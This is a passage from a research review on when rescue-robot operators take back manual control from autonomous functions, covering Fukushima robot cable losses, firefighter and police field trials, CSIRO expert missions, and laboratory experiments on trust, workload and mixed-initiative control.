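The other claim, from Laursen, is that one driver of a ground robot after the meltdown would not let it navigate by itself, and the robot got caught in its own cable. Laursen gives no source for the incident, although he then quotes Kruijff on the need for rescuers to trust robots. Kruijff's own source for the story was a personal communication.

The story most closely resembles the loss of the first Quince on 20 October 2011. The robot had measured radiation on all five floors of the Unit 2 building and was on its way out. fuRo's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, a mission log by the robotics centre that helped develop Quince, records that the communication cable broke and the robot could not return. Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* (2011) instead reports that the robot stopped on the third floor before communication failed.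 Both versions fit a cable that snagged and later broke. TEPCO said only that Quince had become "inoperable", according to Nuclear Engineering International, which gives the radiation on that floor as 40 millisieverts an hour, enough to expose a worker sent to fetch the robot to 20 millisieverts in half an hour.

Laursen's story is therefore well supported on the cable but not on the driver's refusal to use an autonomous mode, which fuRo, METI and the newspaper do not mention. S.H.'s translated posts end in July, so they cannot settle the question. He does describe a threat to a cable on 23 June, but a colleague from his company's headquarters caused it by moving the traffic cones and driving a truck over the cable several times while people shouted at him to stop. The connection dropped two or three times, and S.H. wrote that the team would have lost two robots if the cable had broken.

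A private remark to Kruijff could still be accurate, since someone who was present may have told him about a disagreement that never reached an official report. If so, it matters what the driver refused. Quince's known automatic function positions the flippers. The driver would have chosen the route whether or not it was on, so the cable could have snagged either way. A robot that planned its own route would also have needed software to keep track of the cable behind it.

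Cables also failed on robots from other manufacturers. METI records four such problems at the plant in 15 months:

| Date | Robot | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2011 | Quince 1 | Cable broke in Unit 2; robot could not return |
| 11 July 2012 | Survey Runner (Topy) | Cable link failed in the basement of Unit 3; robot remained there |
| 27 November 2012 | FRIGO-MA (Mitsubishi Electric group) | Fault in the cable winder before the mission; two other robots went instead |
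| 21 December 2012 | Small vehicle carried by Toshiba's walking robot | Cable caught on an obstacle; operators stopped the survey |

The cables affected four robots, so they look like a general hazard of the site. That would be enough to explain the loss of Quince without assuming that a driver was stubborn.

fuRo's list of lessons from the first Quince robot starts with a fully automatic cable winder. It also includes a faster communication link, controls grouped on one controller, a new screen with warnings, and a radio that would let a rescue robot restore contact if the cable broke, so that both robots could return together. The team thus automated cable handling and left the driving to the operator. This gives Kruijff's argument some support, since a driver who has to watch the cable, the stairs and the dosimeter is doing too much. But the team treated this as a problem of workload and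 equipment, and its list contains nothing about persuading operators to trust the robot.

### Newer missions and missing logs

Lichtenfeld and colleagues' mission in the burnt-out German chemical plant is more recent. It is also easier to interpret, because the researchers recorded their practical reasons for removing the robot's assistance module. A reader who knew only that the robot had this module and that the operators drove by hand could easily have concluded that they distrusted it. Readers could make the same mistake about Fukushima, where the reasons are less complete.

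Apart from the German mission, every case here dates from December 2012 or earlier. Since then, teams of robots have mapped tunnels and caves in the DARPA contest with far less steering by operators. We therefore cannot tell from the older disasters what a rescuer would do today with a working waypoint mode.

People close to the robots also wrote most of these reports. A developer has good reason to write about repairing a cable winder, but less reason to report that an operator disliked the software. The absence of distrust from fuRo's account is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. METI's entries draw heavily on TEPCO's press material and concentrate on equipment and results. S.H. was more candid, but IEEE Spectrum published only portions of nearly 50 posts about robots, after the originals had been deleted.

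A useful mission log would list the available control modes, the time of every switch between them, the state of the robot and its communication link at each switch, and the operator's reason in their own words. For Quince's last trip, it would show whether the driver could have used autonomous navigation, and whether the cable was already caught when he took manual control.

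## Field trials with firefighters and expert operators

In a field trial, researchers know which control modes the robot offers and can watch the operator switch between them. The clearest field observation of a return to manual control comes from NIFTi's tunnel trial in December 2011, although the cause is still uncertain.

### Three NIFTi trials in one year

The first trial used no autonomy. In January, firefighters in Dortmund drove two kinds of teleoperated robot through a large garage with crashed cars, a motorbike and debris. To operate one kind, they wore a display that tracked their head movements. The researchers concentrated on the other, a P3-AT with NIFTi's touchscreen controls, which operators spent most of each run driving.

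Kruijff and colleagues found it hard to explain why the firefighters had so much difficulty with teleoperation, since their sketch maps were accurate. The researchers added a scale model of the robot to its on-screen map, offered more views of that map and let operators steer with spoken commands. They also worked on making the robot more autonomous.

In July, firefighters and scientists worked together in 45-minute missions with a ground robot and a drone. One site was a multi-storey house that was on fire in the scenario. People again controlled both robots by hand, so these exercises could not show whether anyone would accept autonomy. The researchers recorded more than 12 hours of radio traffic and studied how team members talked to each other.

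When stress was low, vague roles and loose radio rules did little harm. Under time pressure and a heavy workload, the lack of protocol could destroy the team's cohesion. Radio and face-to-face conversation became overloaded, several people gave orders to the same team member, and knowledge of the site no longer spread through the team. In the most effective teams, the mission commander always took the lead.

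Strict rules also had a drawback. A safety director stood within sight of each robot and knew its surroundings best, but the protocol forbade describing them except to prevent damage. Kruijff reports that people at the control post often relied on their own insights instead.

Kruijff and colleagues concluded that an autonomous robot would have to fit into a team like this. A robot that picks its own route gives an already busy team another set of decisions to keep track of, whereas an operator who drives by hand knows who chose the next move.

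By December the project had a sturdy outdoor robot with enough power and bandwidth, software to plan tasks and paths, and several levels of autonomy. The researchers expected operators to drive by hand only where autonomous navigation worked badly, and to use the time saved to look around. Seven people took turns as operator over a week at the Montelibretti training area. Each session lasted about four hours, including instruction, a mission of 40 to 45 minutes, and debriefing. The search area was 10 metres wide, reached 25 metres into a real tunnel, and contained wrecked vehicles, pallets, barrels, debris and artificial smoke.

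All the operators began by sending the robot to waypoints, using speech and the touchscreen. After about 5 metres, a fifth of the route, they all took back control. Kruijff and colleagues plot a typical path, on which the user covered the rest of the route with small commands or manual control.

### What changed after 5 metres

At that point in the tunnel, the path became harder to drive and many more objects came into view. Kruijff and colleagues think distrust and poor transparency are more likely to have caused the takeovers than slow or failing navigation, but they consider it too early for a definite conclusion.

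The researchers' main evidence is that the robot too often failed to complete an action, or broke it off, without adequately explaining why, so operators had little chance to build up trust. But the failures and the missing explanations occurred together. Separating their effects would have required some runs in which the robot failed and explained why, and others in which it drove well and explained nothing. The trial had neither, so it cannot show what better transparency would have changed.

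The researchers also don't seem to have measured trust directly. Kruijff lists heart rate, facial expressions, observers' notes on tasks and communication, and ratings of cognitive load every two minutes, but no questionnaire about trust. Inferring distrust from the takeovers and then using it to explain them would be circular.

Operators may also have left waypoint navigation because the scene was crowded. Inspecting a wreck takes many short, exact movements, and setting a waypoint for each may take more time than it saves, as with the autopilot in Kirlik's experiment. If so, operators might have switched to manual control even with a planner they trusted, which never failed and explained everything it did.

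The operators also all switched to manual control at about the same place. In Lee and Moray's model, people with different levels of self-confidence should give up on the same robot at different times, so something about the tunnel or the software may have forced the change. Distrust is still a possible explanation, because the same run of failures could have lowered everyone's trust at once, and seven people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

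Kruijff and colleagues say they had a person stand in for the speech recogniser to avoid unnecessary complications. Recognition errors by software therefore cannot explain the takeovers. However, the person may have understood the operators better than software would have, so the operators might have given up on the interface even sooner with real speech recognition.

The trial shows that operators abandoned waypoints with this robot once the tunnel became cluttered, but it does not test the broader claim by Kruijff and colleagues that unsure operators keep control of even a capable robot. Testing that claim would require a robot that drives well through clutter but still leaves its operator unsure, and the robot at Montelibretti did not drive well enough.

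### Nuclear responders and police officers

In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) describe five days they spent in Karlsruhe with KHG, the emergency response service of the German nuclear industry. KHG's robots have no autonomous functions, so nobody in the exercise could switch from autonomous to manual control. The researchers themselves were the trainee operators. They took notes, photos and videos and talked informally with KHG's staff, but did not collect data formally, to avoid interfering with the exercise.

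Training started with the robots' physical features and some driving in an open area. The trainees then learned to operate the robot's arm using its camera images and practised with the control units. They mainly used a Telemax, a robot with flippers, four cameras and a jointed arm. A small camera robot with its own operator followed the Telemax to provide a view of it from outside. KHG uses this arrangement on every remote mission.

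In a warm-up mission, the trainees drove the Telemax out of a warehouse full of vehicles and through a small opening into a badly lit gazebo. There they used the arm to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and let a steel ball run down it. Even this was stressful because the view was narrow and the video lagged.

The main mission simulated a contaminated room. The operator hooked a wire loop over the door handle, then opened the door by moving the arm while reversing the robot. The robot then extended its flippers to cross a steep ramp behind the door. The operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, take the lid off a shielded container, put the object inside and then repeat the steps in reverse to leave. Three operators took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed extra help, and a spotter standing near the robot had to guide an operator out. As the trainees tired,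 they made many unnecessary movements.

Chiou and colleagues see the operator's attention as the main limit on performance. They distinguish between the perceptual demands of narrow, unsteady camera views and the task demands of controlling the robot and its arm. Operators face both at once. Better maps and displays ease the perceptual demands but do little about the task demands. Even with a clear view of the door handle, the trainees would have had to coordinate the arm with the wheels, so a more transparent robot could still be exhausting to drive.

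The experience of three beginners, who are also robotics researchers, cannot show how KHG's professionals cope with the same work. The paper's evidence on attitudes to autonomy comes from conversations with the staff. Chiou and colleagues found that KHG wants robots that are reliable, simple and easy to learn, and they describe responders as very cautious about any new technology that nobody has systematically tested. This caution is sensible for a service whose robots must work whenever they are needed, and it need not reflect a dislike of autonomy in particular.

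Chiou and colleagues recommend introducing autonomy gradually through variable autonomy, and KHG's professional operators said in conversation that they wanted something similar. But the exercise didn't test this proposal, and Chiou had already published experiments supporting it. Chiou and colleagues also blame a lack of trust when robots with autonomous functions are deployed under pure teleoperation. They base this on other deployments, including Fukushima, where the evidence for such distrust is thin.

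Four Dutch police officers, by contrast, did try a robot with several modes in the drug-laboratory test in *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*. They received five minutes of instruction on the teleoperation controls and a short explanation of the screen, then used a four-legged Spot robot in a mock-up laboratory of about 15 by 20 metres. They first had to supervise the robot while it searched for three hazards by itself. They also had to take over twice, using a virtual-reality headset, a hand controller and a foot pedal, to put a bottle of pretend toxic chemical safely into a waste box.

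These takeovers were planned. The designers had even programmed the robot to request teleoperation when it detected a person or a container. A log of the test would therefore include switches to manual control that were unrelated to distrust.

Although the officers preferred "teleoperation first, autonomy second", they welcomed several automatic functions while driving by hand. Markers on the map helped them spot rooms they had missed. When they finished a room, they could let the robot drive itself to the next unexplored one, which saved mental effort. If the connection was poor, the robot could return to radio range by itself. The officers were evidently willing to hand over tedious driving as long as they stayed in charge of the mission.

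The test involved only four officers, who had little practice, so it can only suggest what responders may want. The paper gives no measure of trust or count of unplanned takeovers. The officers also compared the system with their current robots after a single session, when anything unfamiliar would seem a big step. They might have changed their minds after a month of use, and rescuers searching for a victim might weigh speed and control differently.

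### Experts who know their robots

Experience with robots does not prevent bad takeovers. At the 2002 Robot Rescue Competition, a robot stopped at a clear Plexiglas panel, and its user switched to manual control and drove it through the panel. Clear plastic hardly shows in a camera picture, so the stop may well have looked like a fault. The robot had stopped correctly, and a message that its sensors had found an obstacle might have prevented the damage. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the harm of poor transparency better than Montelibretti, where the robot actually had trouble driving.

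The largest body of field evidence on expert operators comes from CSIRO. Robinson and colleagues analysed 16 missions totalling 10 hours. Four were hour-long runs in caves, in which the operators used teleoperation only 3.6 per cent of the time. The robots and operators found 16 of the 44 hidden objects, and an operator found two of those by inspecting the map. Because the operators had steered so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed them at all.

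They compared the two arrangements directly in 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane, with ramps, stairs, tunnels and narrow gaps. In six missions the operator could set priorities, place waypoints or drive the robots, while in the other six the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed what they found. Each mission had 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. Most teams had two tracked robots and one Spot. The two operators each had about 100 hours of experience with the system.

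| Missions | Objects found with an operator | Objects found by autonomy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report that the autonomous robots found 81 objects, or 84 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the teams with an operator. Their lists for the individual missions add up to 79. The difference matches two objects that the robots in mission 8 found after time ran out.

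Most of the operators' advantage comes from missions 5 and 6, where an added obstacle had created a narrow passage and the robots on their own made little progress beyond it. One robot squeezed through but then received no further task. The operator watching thought that a short stretch of teleoperation or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In the other five pairs combined, the score was 76 to 72, so operators made little difference except when the robots got stuck.

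Teams with an operator covered 17,714 square metres, 11 per cent more than the 15,937 that the robots covered alone, and their robots travelled 14 per cent farther. Two safety events happened while an operator was in charge, when one robot tried to climb a steep ramp and another fell into a ditch. Three happened without an operator, when one robot got caught on equipment, another fell over and a third pulled on temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues calculate 34 per cent fewer events per minute of robot time with an operator, but there were only five events, and one more with an operator would have removed the difference.

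Directing robots slowed the operators' other work. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find when they were also directing robots, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they were not. After looking, they took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it when directing robots, and 31 seconds when not. Part of this gap may come from the order of the missions, because each operator ran the course himself first and had already seen most of the objects by the time he watched the robots do it alone.

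### When experts stepped in

In the six missions with an operator, the robots spent 70 per cent of the time in directed autonomy and 12 per cent in full autonomy. Robinson and colleagues give two conflicting figures for teleoperation, 1.25 and 7.6 per cent of mission time. Both are small. The experts could use any mode, and they mostly chose to set priorities and let the robots navigate on their own.

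The operators took over mostly for practical reasons. They sent robots to areas that looked promising, split them up to cover more ground, and helped them through gaps and past obstacles. They also took over to save time, because the planning software needed time to compute a path and limited the robot's speed. An operator with a good radio link could drive faster. Near the end of a mission, with one robot down and another making slow progress, one operator switched to the joystick to save time, though he also mentioned "panic" when asked how he decided to switch.

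One operator in charge of several robots explained that he could do nothing else while teleoperating one with the joystick, so if two needed help at once, he had to choose between them. He therefore preferred to steer a robot through a gap for ten seconds and then return it to autonomy. These brief takeovers differed from the lasting return to manual driving at Montelibretti.

Some takeovers did harm. An operator recalled an earlier run in a cave in which he and his colleagues took over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, then rolled the robots over and damaged the hardware. After watching a robot get through a door by itself, an operator thought he would probably have done more damage by driving it. These remarks do not show how often takeovers go wrong, but the cave run is a first-hand account of distrust leading to a takeover, which the disaster reports from Fukushima and elsewhere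 do not include.

The operators became more confident after watching the autonomous missions. One had expected the robots' chosen paths to leave too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they covered it in time. Another said the robots were more capable than he had thought, though less efficient than when he could step in. One recalled the old habit of intervening, saying "you just want to take over because you don't trust them". The operators planned to intervene less in future.

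These statements come from ten-minute interviews with two people who had worked with the system for at least two years. Robinson and colleagues do not report any later missions in which the operators intervened less. The software had also improved a great deal in the preceding 6 to 12 months, which may explain part of the new trust.

The interviews suggest that operators may not always need to understand a robot before they trust it and delegate to it. The operators let the robots do most of the driving, although they could not always tell what the robots were going to do and asked for clearer warnings of dangerous ground and faults. Apparently they trusted the results they had seen over many missions, even when they could not explain a particular decision. A firefighter using a robot for the first time has not seen those results and may depend much more on what the screen shows.

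### Stress in the field

If stress makes operators return to manual control, field trials should show stress rising before they take over. The trials show plenty of stress but seldom show when it occurred. In Dortmund, signs of stress increased as soon as the robot entered smoke, according to Kruijff, although the firefighters rated their cognitive load as average and fairly constant. In the July exercises, software classified stress correctly from the sound of people's voices 74 per cent of the time. Stress varied most in those who used the radio a lot, including the ground robot's operator. But operators teleoperated all these robots, so stress could not have caused a change of mode.

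At Montelibretti the operators again rated their workload as average, but other observations suggested that they were frustrated and stressed. Kruijff does not report whether their heart rates rose before or after they took back control. The operators may have taken over because they were stressed, or a failing robot may have caused both the stress and the takeover. The recordings could in principle have shown which, but he was still analysing them when he wrote.

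One of CSIRO's experts linked his mood to his behaviour more directly. After trouble with the robots, he was in a worse mood than the day before and felt a stronger need to intervene, though he wasn't sure whether his mood or a harder course was the reason. He also believed that stress from before a mission carried over and made him perform worse.

Manual control can itself be stressful. Robinson and colleagues found that the two operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could control the robots than when they only watched. One called the autonomous missions less stressful but more frustrating, because he wanted to help and was not allowed to. He also worried less because safety staff were watching the robots, which a rescuer at a real disaster could not count on. An operator who takes the joystick may therefore end up with more work and more stress,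 whether he was already stressed or was calm until the robot got stuck.

### Developers and responders

The responders at Montelibretti stopped using waypoints after 5 metres, while CSIRO's experts rarely used the joystick. Knowledge of the system may explain the difference. The experts knew which gaps their robots could pass and how long a robot might hesitate before it found a way out, while the responders had to learn the robot within a four-hour session.

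But the trials differed in many other ways. CSIRO's software was about ten years newer. Its operators had three or four robots each and could not have driven them all by hand, whereas a NIFTi operator had one. CSIRO's robots detected objects automatically and sent pictures of them, so the operator seldom had to steer a camera towards a car window. The experts also knew the test site, although the researchers changed the layout every day. These differences, rather than the operators' backgrounds, might explain why firefighters took over from NIFTi's robot at 5 metres and CSIRO's developers left their robots alone.

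*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison because all participants supervised the same robot in the same places. The study was run in simulation, so it adds no new field evidence. The participants were staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University: 11 novices, 11 people who knew robotics but not this simulator, and 5 experienced users. They watched a tracked robot explore four tunnels based on real ones. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, but could not drive the robot by hand.

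Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced users. They reacted to plain signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced users gave it time to recover. The researchers then continued the simulation from each waypoint. The robot explored more ground with help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help.

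People who knew robotics but not the simulator waited almost as long as experienced users before stepping in. General knowledge of how such robots fail may therefore matter more than familiarity with a particular system. Self-confidence does not explain the pattern. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0, experienced users at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered. By Lee and Moray's reasoning, the experienced users should have stepped in sooner than the less confident intermediate group, unless they also trusted the robot more.

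Jiang and colleagues appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four. Doing so can make a difference look more certain than it is. No firefighter took part, and university novices may behave differently from rescuers who lack robotics training but know how to search a burning building.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice a problem themselves. Such requests would suit responders who cannot tell a pause from a failure. One of CSIRO's operators suggested letting newcomers watch the robots complete a course autonomously before taking the controls themselves. Kruijff and colleagues mention no such demonstration for NIFTi's operators, and the Dutch officers had only a short briefing. Nobody in these trials tested whether an hour of watching would make a firefighter wait longer before taking over, or whether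 waiting would help if the robot then got stuck.

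## Laboratory experiments on when operators take over

In a laboratory, researchers can make a robot fail at a chosen moment, or give its operator a second task, and record when control switches between the two. This lets them test some of the explanations that the field trials could not separate. Most of their participants are students, and many of the robots are simulated.

### More manual driving in later trials

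*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analysed an experiment in which teams of two searched a simulated building with 24 robots. The robots explored by themselves, guided by a path planner. The operators watched the camera feeds, marked victims on a map, and could take over any one robot and drive it. Each team did three 25-minute trials in the same building, with 34 victims in new places each time.

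Operators spent more time on teleoperation in later trials than in earlier ones, and the effect of trial order was statistically significant (F(2,141) = 7.37, p < 0.001). In interviews afterwards, many participants said they could not trust the path planner. It sent robots back to places they had already explored, sometimes several times, and left other places unexplored. Gao and colleagues infer that operators lost trust over the three trials and therefore stepped in more.

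Practice could also have caused this rise. By the start of the third trial, the operators had spent 50 minutes in the building, so they could probably tell sooner which rooms the robots had missed. They had also become better practised at driving. In Lee and Moray's model, growing confidence in one's own driving has the same effect as falling trust in the planner. The paper reports no trust ratings that would separate these two causes, and the interviews came too late to show when the complaints began. A better test would be to give some teams a new building or an improved planner in the third trial, and ask everyone about trust after each trial.

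Gao and colleagues also sorted the trials into three groups by how often operators took over. Operators found significantly fewer victims in the group with the fewest takeovers than in the groups with moderate and frequent takeovers, which did about equally well. The participants' low opinion of the planner therefore seems to have been accurate, and some manual driving made up for its weaknesses. But the operators chose how much to drive, so the better drivers may have driven more and found more victims.

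The paper then builds the trust explanation into a computer model. The simulated operator judges the planner by dividing the rate at which the team finds victims by the rate she expected. Her trust moves gradually towards this judgement, and the lower her trust, the more often she takes over. Her takeovers help the search, but overload starts to reduce the benefit once her workload passes about 70 per cent.

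The model reproduced the final number of victims found in each group to within 2.3 per cent. Its settings differed between groups only in the operator's initial trust and how quickly that trust changed. Initial trust was 15 per cent for the group that took over most, 60 per cent for the middle group and 95 per cent for the group that took over least. Gao and colleagues chose these values to fit the data, so the match is not evidence that the operators differed in trust. The model reproduced takeovers less accurately. It accounted for 81 per cent of their variation over time in the middle group, but only 41 per cent in the group that took over most and 20 per cent in the group that took over least, where there was little variation to explain.

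As a simplification, the model keeps the operator's expected rate of finds fixed, even though finds become rarer as fewer victims remain. The modelled operator therefore loses trust in the planner even when it works as well as it did at the start.

### Failures at chosen moments

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants took a real robot through a slalom course as fast as they could, passing each gate on the correct side while doing other tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they drove and the software gave some protection against collisions. The researchers made the workload so high that participants needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. They also programmed the robot to turn the wrong way sometimes, and varied the timing of these periods of low reliability between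 runs.

The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. The researchers controlled when the robot became unreliable and balanced the order of the runs, so practice is a much less plausible explanation here than in the multi-robot search.

The experiment still does not show that lower trust caused the switches. If a robot turns the wrong way at a gate, its operator has to correct it however much she trusts it, and the mistake may separately lower her trust. Trust also depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance, so an operator who hits an obstacle while driving might give the robot a lower rating for her own mistake.

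### Measuring trust while the robot is moving

Researchers usually ask operators about trust after a run. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) object that this hides changes during the run, and that people give too much weight to what happened first and last. A failure halfway round the course could make an operator take over but hardly affect her trust rating at the end.

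The group therefore developed a way to measure trust during operation. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, failures had a direct and immediate influence on trust. If trust can fall this fast, an operator could lose it within one rescue mission, much sooner than in Lee and Moray's work on process control.

The project also found that operators trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness. Perhaps they noticed fewer of its mistakes, or depended on it more because they could not see enough to drive it themselves. Either way, a high trust rating may come from an operator who has lost track of the robot.

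In *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022) plan to estimate trust and cognitive load without interrupting rescuers during a mission. They would combine reaction times, gaze, bodily signals, data from the robot and the operators' own assessments. In one planned experiment, operators would switch between teleoperation and semi-autonomous driving while the researchers varied the obstacles and made sensors fail. The researchers intend to recruit experienced rescue operators, which would make this a closer test of responders than the slalom course. The paper describes the design but reports no trust measurements from it.

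Webb and Hunt's comparison of how people and robots move also aims to measure trust indirectly. All such measures are ambiguous. An operator may react slowly because she trusts the robot, is tired or finds the decision hard, so researchers first have to check the measure against what operators report about their trust.

### A person in the robot's place

Researchers can also study a capable robot before one exists by asking a person to play it. In *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue* (Bartlett, 2015), 20 pairs at Arizona State University searched an office building made in the video game Minecraft. One partner moved through the building as the "robot". The other, the operator, could not see the screen and had to mark what the robot found on a map. The map contained deliberate mistakes, such as missing walls, to imitate a damaged building.

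Ten pairs worked with a "remote" robot, which acted only on the operator's explicit instructions. The other ten worked with an "intelligent" robot, which made the search plan and acted on its own judgement. Each pair had 15 minutes to press buttons on coloured blocks that stood for survivors and to avoid the ones that stood for hazards. Some survivors counted only in the first eight minutes.

| Measure | Remote robot | Intelligent robot | Significant difference? |
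|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 38 | 17.5 | 22.6 | Yes, after adjustment (p = 0.020) |
| Rooms the operator marked correctly, out of 18 | 6.6 | 9.0 | No (p = 0.299) |
| Operator's trust in partner | 3.04 | 3.13 | No |
| Operator's workload, from 0 to 20 | 9.75 | 5.88 | Yes |
| Words the operator spoke | 938 | 231 | Yes |

The clearest benefit was a lower workload for the operator. Operators with an intelligent partner spoke about a quarter as many words and rated the task as much less demanding, while the partner's workload hardly changed. The improvement in the score is less certain. It was statistically significant only after Bartlett adjusted for five characteristics of the teams, four of which came from the same ten-question test of spatial ability. Without the adjustment, the averages and their spread give a p-value of roughly 0.18.

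Bartlett also claims in the abstract that the operator had better situation awareness, and Bartlett and Cooke (2015) make the same claim in the conference version, *Human-robot teaming in urban search and rescue*. The measure of awareness, the number of rooms marked correctly, does not support this claim because the difference was not significant. The difference may also partly reflect a habit of numbering the rooms on the map. Seven operators with an intelligent partner numbered them, compared with four with a remote partner.

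The intelligent partner had a copy of the map and the remote one did not, so the comparison mixes the effects of autonomy and access to information. Nobody could switch modes, so the study provides no direct evidence about takeovers. But its trust result fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, because operators directed their partner much less without reporting more trust in it.

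### Who may switch, and how well people do it

In a system with variable autonomy, control can switch between the operator and the software. Only the operator can make the switch under human-initiative control, and only the software can under robot-initiative control. Under mixed-initiative control, either can make the switch and each can override the other.

Operators switch control modes for three reasons, according to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*. Sometimes they return to a mode they prefer, perhaps because they like to be in control. Sometimes they anticipate trouble, for example by taking the joypad when noise starts to appear in the sensor readings. At other times they react to performance that has already worsened.

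Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested whether people switch sensibly between manual control and autonomy. The 23 participants with usable data guided a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back three times. They used only a joystick in one run, only set waypoints for the robot to reach autonomously in another, and were free to switch between the two in a third.

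The researchers handicapped the robot and the operator in different parts of the maze. In one area, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made autonomous navigation worse. In another, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing a pair of three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the two shapes were the same. They told participants to put the cards first and drive only if they had attention to spare.

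Participants who could switch took 414 seconds on average, compared with 430 with the joystick and 484 with autonomy alone. They had about as few collisions as with autonomy alone and far fewer than with the joystick. Most of the joystick collisions happened when people tried to drive and do the card task at the same time. Participants who could switch seem to have let the robot drive itself during the card task, or stopped it.

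The maze was designed to favour switching, with an area where each mode did badly. The participants had also practised with both handicaps, and could start only after completing a training course in each mode without a collision. The experiment is good evidence that trained people can choose well between modes when the better one is this clear, but the choice may be less clear in a collapsed building.

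Participants found the switching mode less demanding than the joystick but more demanding than autonomy alone, perhaps because they had to keep deciding whether to drive the robot themselves. Many still preferred it, and some called it "more fun". Operators may therefore take control partly because they find driving more engaging than watching.

### How a controller judges that something is wrong

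Mixed-initiative control needs software that can detect when the current driver is doing badly. The controller in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy* does this by calculating the current error, *e*, which is the robot's ideal speed towards its destination minus its actual speed. A second path planner calculates the ideal speed from a map and a destination, ignoring sensor noise and any obstacle missing from the map.

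A robot may slow down for a moment without anything being wrong, so the controller works with a running average, *E*:

E(now) = 0.06 × e(now) + 0.94 × E(before)

In the original version, control switched to the other driver when this average exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If a robot stops when it should be moving, and the error stays at 0.1 metres per second, the largest the controller allows for, the average rises from zero to 0.046 after ten updates and passes 0.07 at the twentieth. A stop shorter than that does not cause a switch.

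The researchers chose these two values by replaying the 2016 runs and finding the settings that best matched the moments when operators had switched. But the controller switched far too often in a pilot test, so they replaced the fixed limit with fuzzy logic, which grades the error as small, medium or large with overlapping boundaries. It now switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because an operator who is reversing is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

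The controller does not measure trust, stress or attention. Its error is the same whether a robot is standing still because the operator is busy with something else or because she is studying a victim.

### Mixed-initiative control in a simulator and in a building

Sixteen participants from the 2016 experiment returned seven months later and drove through the same simulated maze with the new controller. In one run, either the operator or the controller could switch control modes, and in the other only the controller could. The researchers compared these runs with the participants' earlier ones.

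The next experiment used a real robot in a university building, with 12 volunteers, 8 of whom had taken part before. The operators searched three areas for hazard signs and "victims" (a toy meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one). After each area, they had to sketch what they had found on a floor plan. The robot encountered shiny surfaces that disrupted its laser readings, a box that was missing from its map, and weak Wi-Fi in one office.

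| Setting | Who could switch | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 23 people | Nobody (joystick only) | 430 | 2.43 | 47.8 | – |
| | Nobody (autonomy only) | 484 | 0.61 | 35.2 | – |
| | Operator | 414 | 0.57 | 41.4 | – |
| Simulator, 16 of them | Operator (earlier runs) | 419 | 0.63 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| | Operator or controller | 374 | 0.38 | 33.2 | 13.6 |
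| | Controller | 392 | 0.81 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (joypad only) | 366 | 0.25 | 38.9 | – |
| | Operator | 328 | 0.08 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| | Operator or controller | 350 | 0.08 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

In the simulator, people were faster and reported less workload when the controller could step in. However, they already knew the maze by then, so practice may explain much of the gain, as it may in the multi-robot search. The comparison between the two new runs is fairer because the researchers varied their order. Participants finished 18 seconds sooner when they could also switch control themselves, but found the task slightly more demanding. Having to decide about control evidently adds to an operator's workload.

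The controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the shared runs, and none for four participants. Its presence may have helped more than the switches it made. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

People also differed greatly in how often they switched, and those who had switched often seven months earlier did so again (a correlation of 0.85). Frequent switchers performed neither better nor worse than others. Some takeovers may therefore reflect an operator's personal style more than anything the robot does.

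With the real robot, operators who could switch were again faster than those limited to the joypad, and they found the work easier. This supports the 2016 result under less artificial conditions. But adding the controller no longer helped, as times with mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from those in either of the other modes.

### Conflicts over control

The researchers attribute the disappointing result with the real robot mainly to conflicts over control. Some operators moved closer to a hazard sign to read it, or wanted better light on it. Others struggled to get past the unexpected box. The controller was still set to reach the centre of the room, so it detected poor progress and switched to autonomy. The operator, who had not finished, then switched back to manual control.

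The number of switches fits this account. Runs with mixed-initiative control had six more switches than runs in which only the operator could switch. The controller started 3.4 switches per run, and if operators had reversed every one, the total would have risen by about 6.8. Runs in which the controller switched more often also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed the runs, or the controller may have intervened more when an operator was already struggling.

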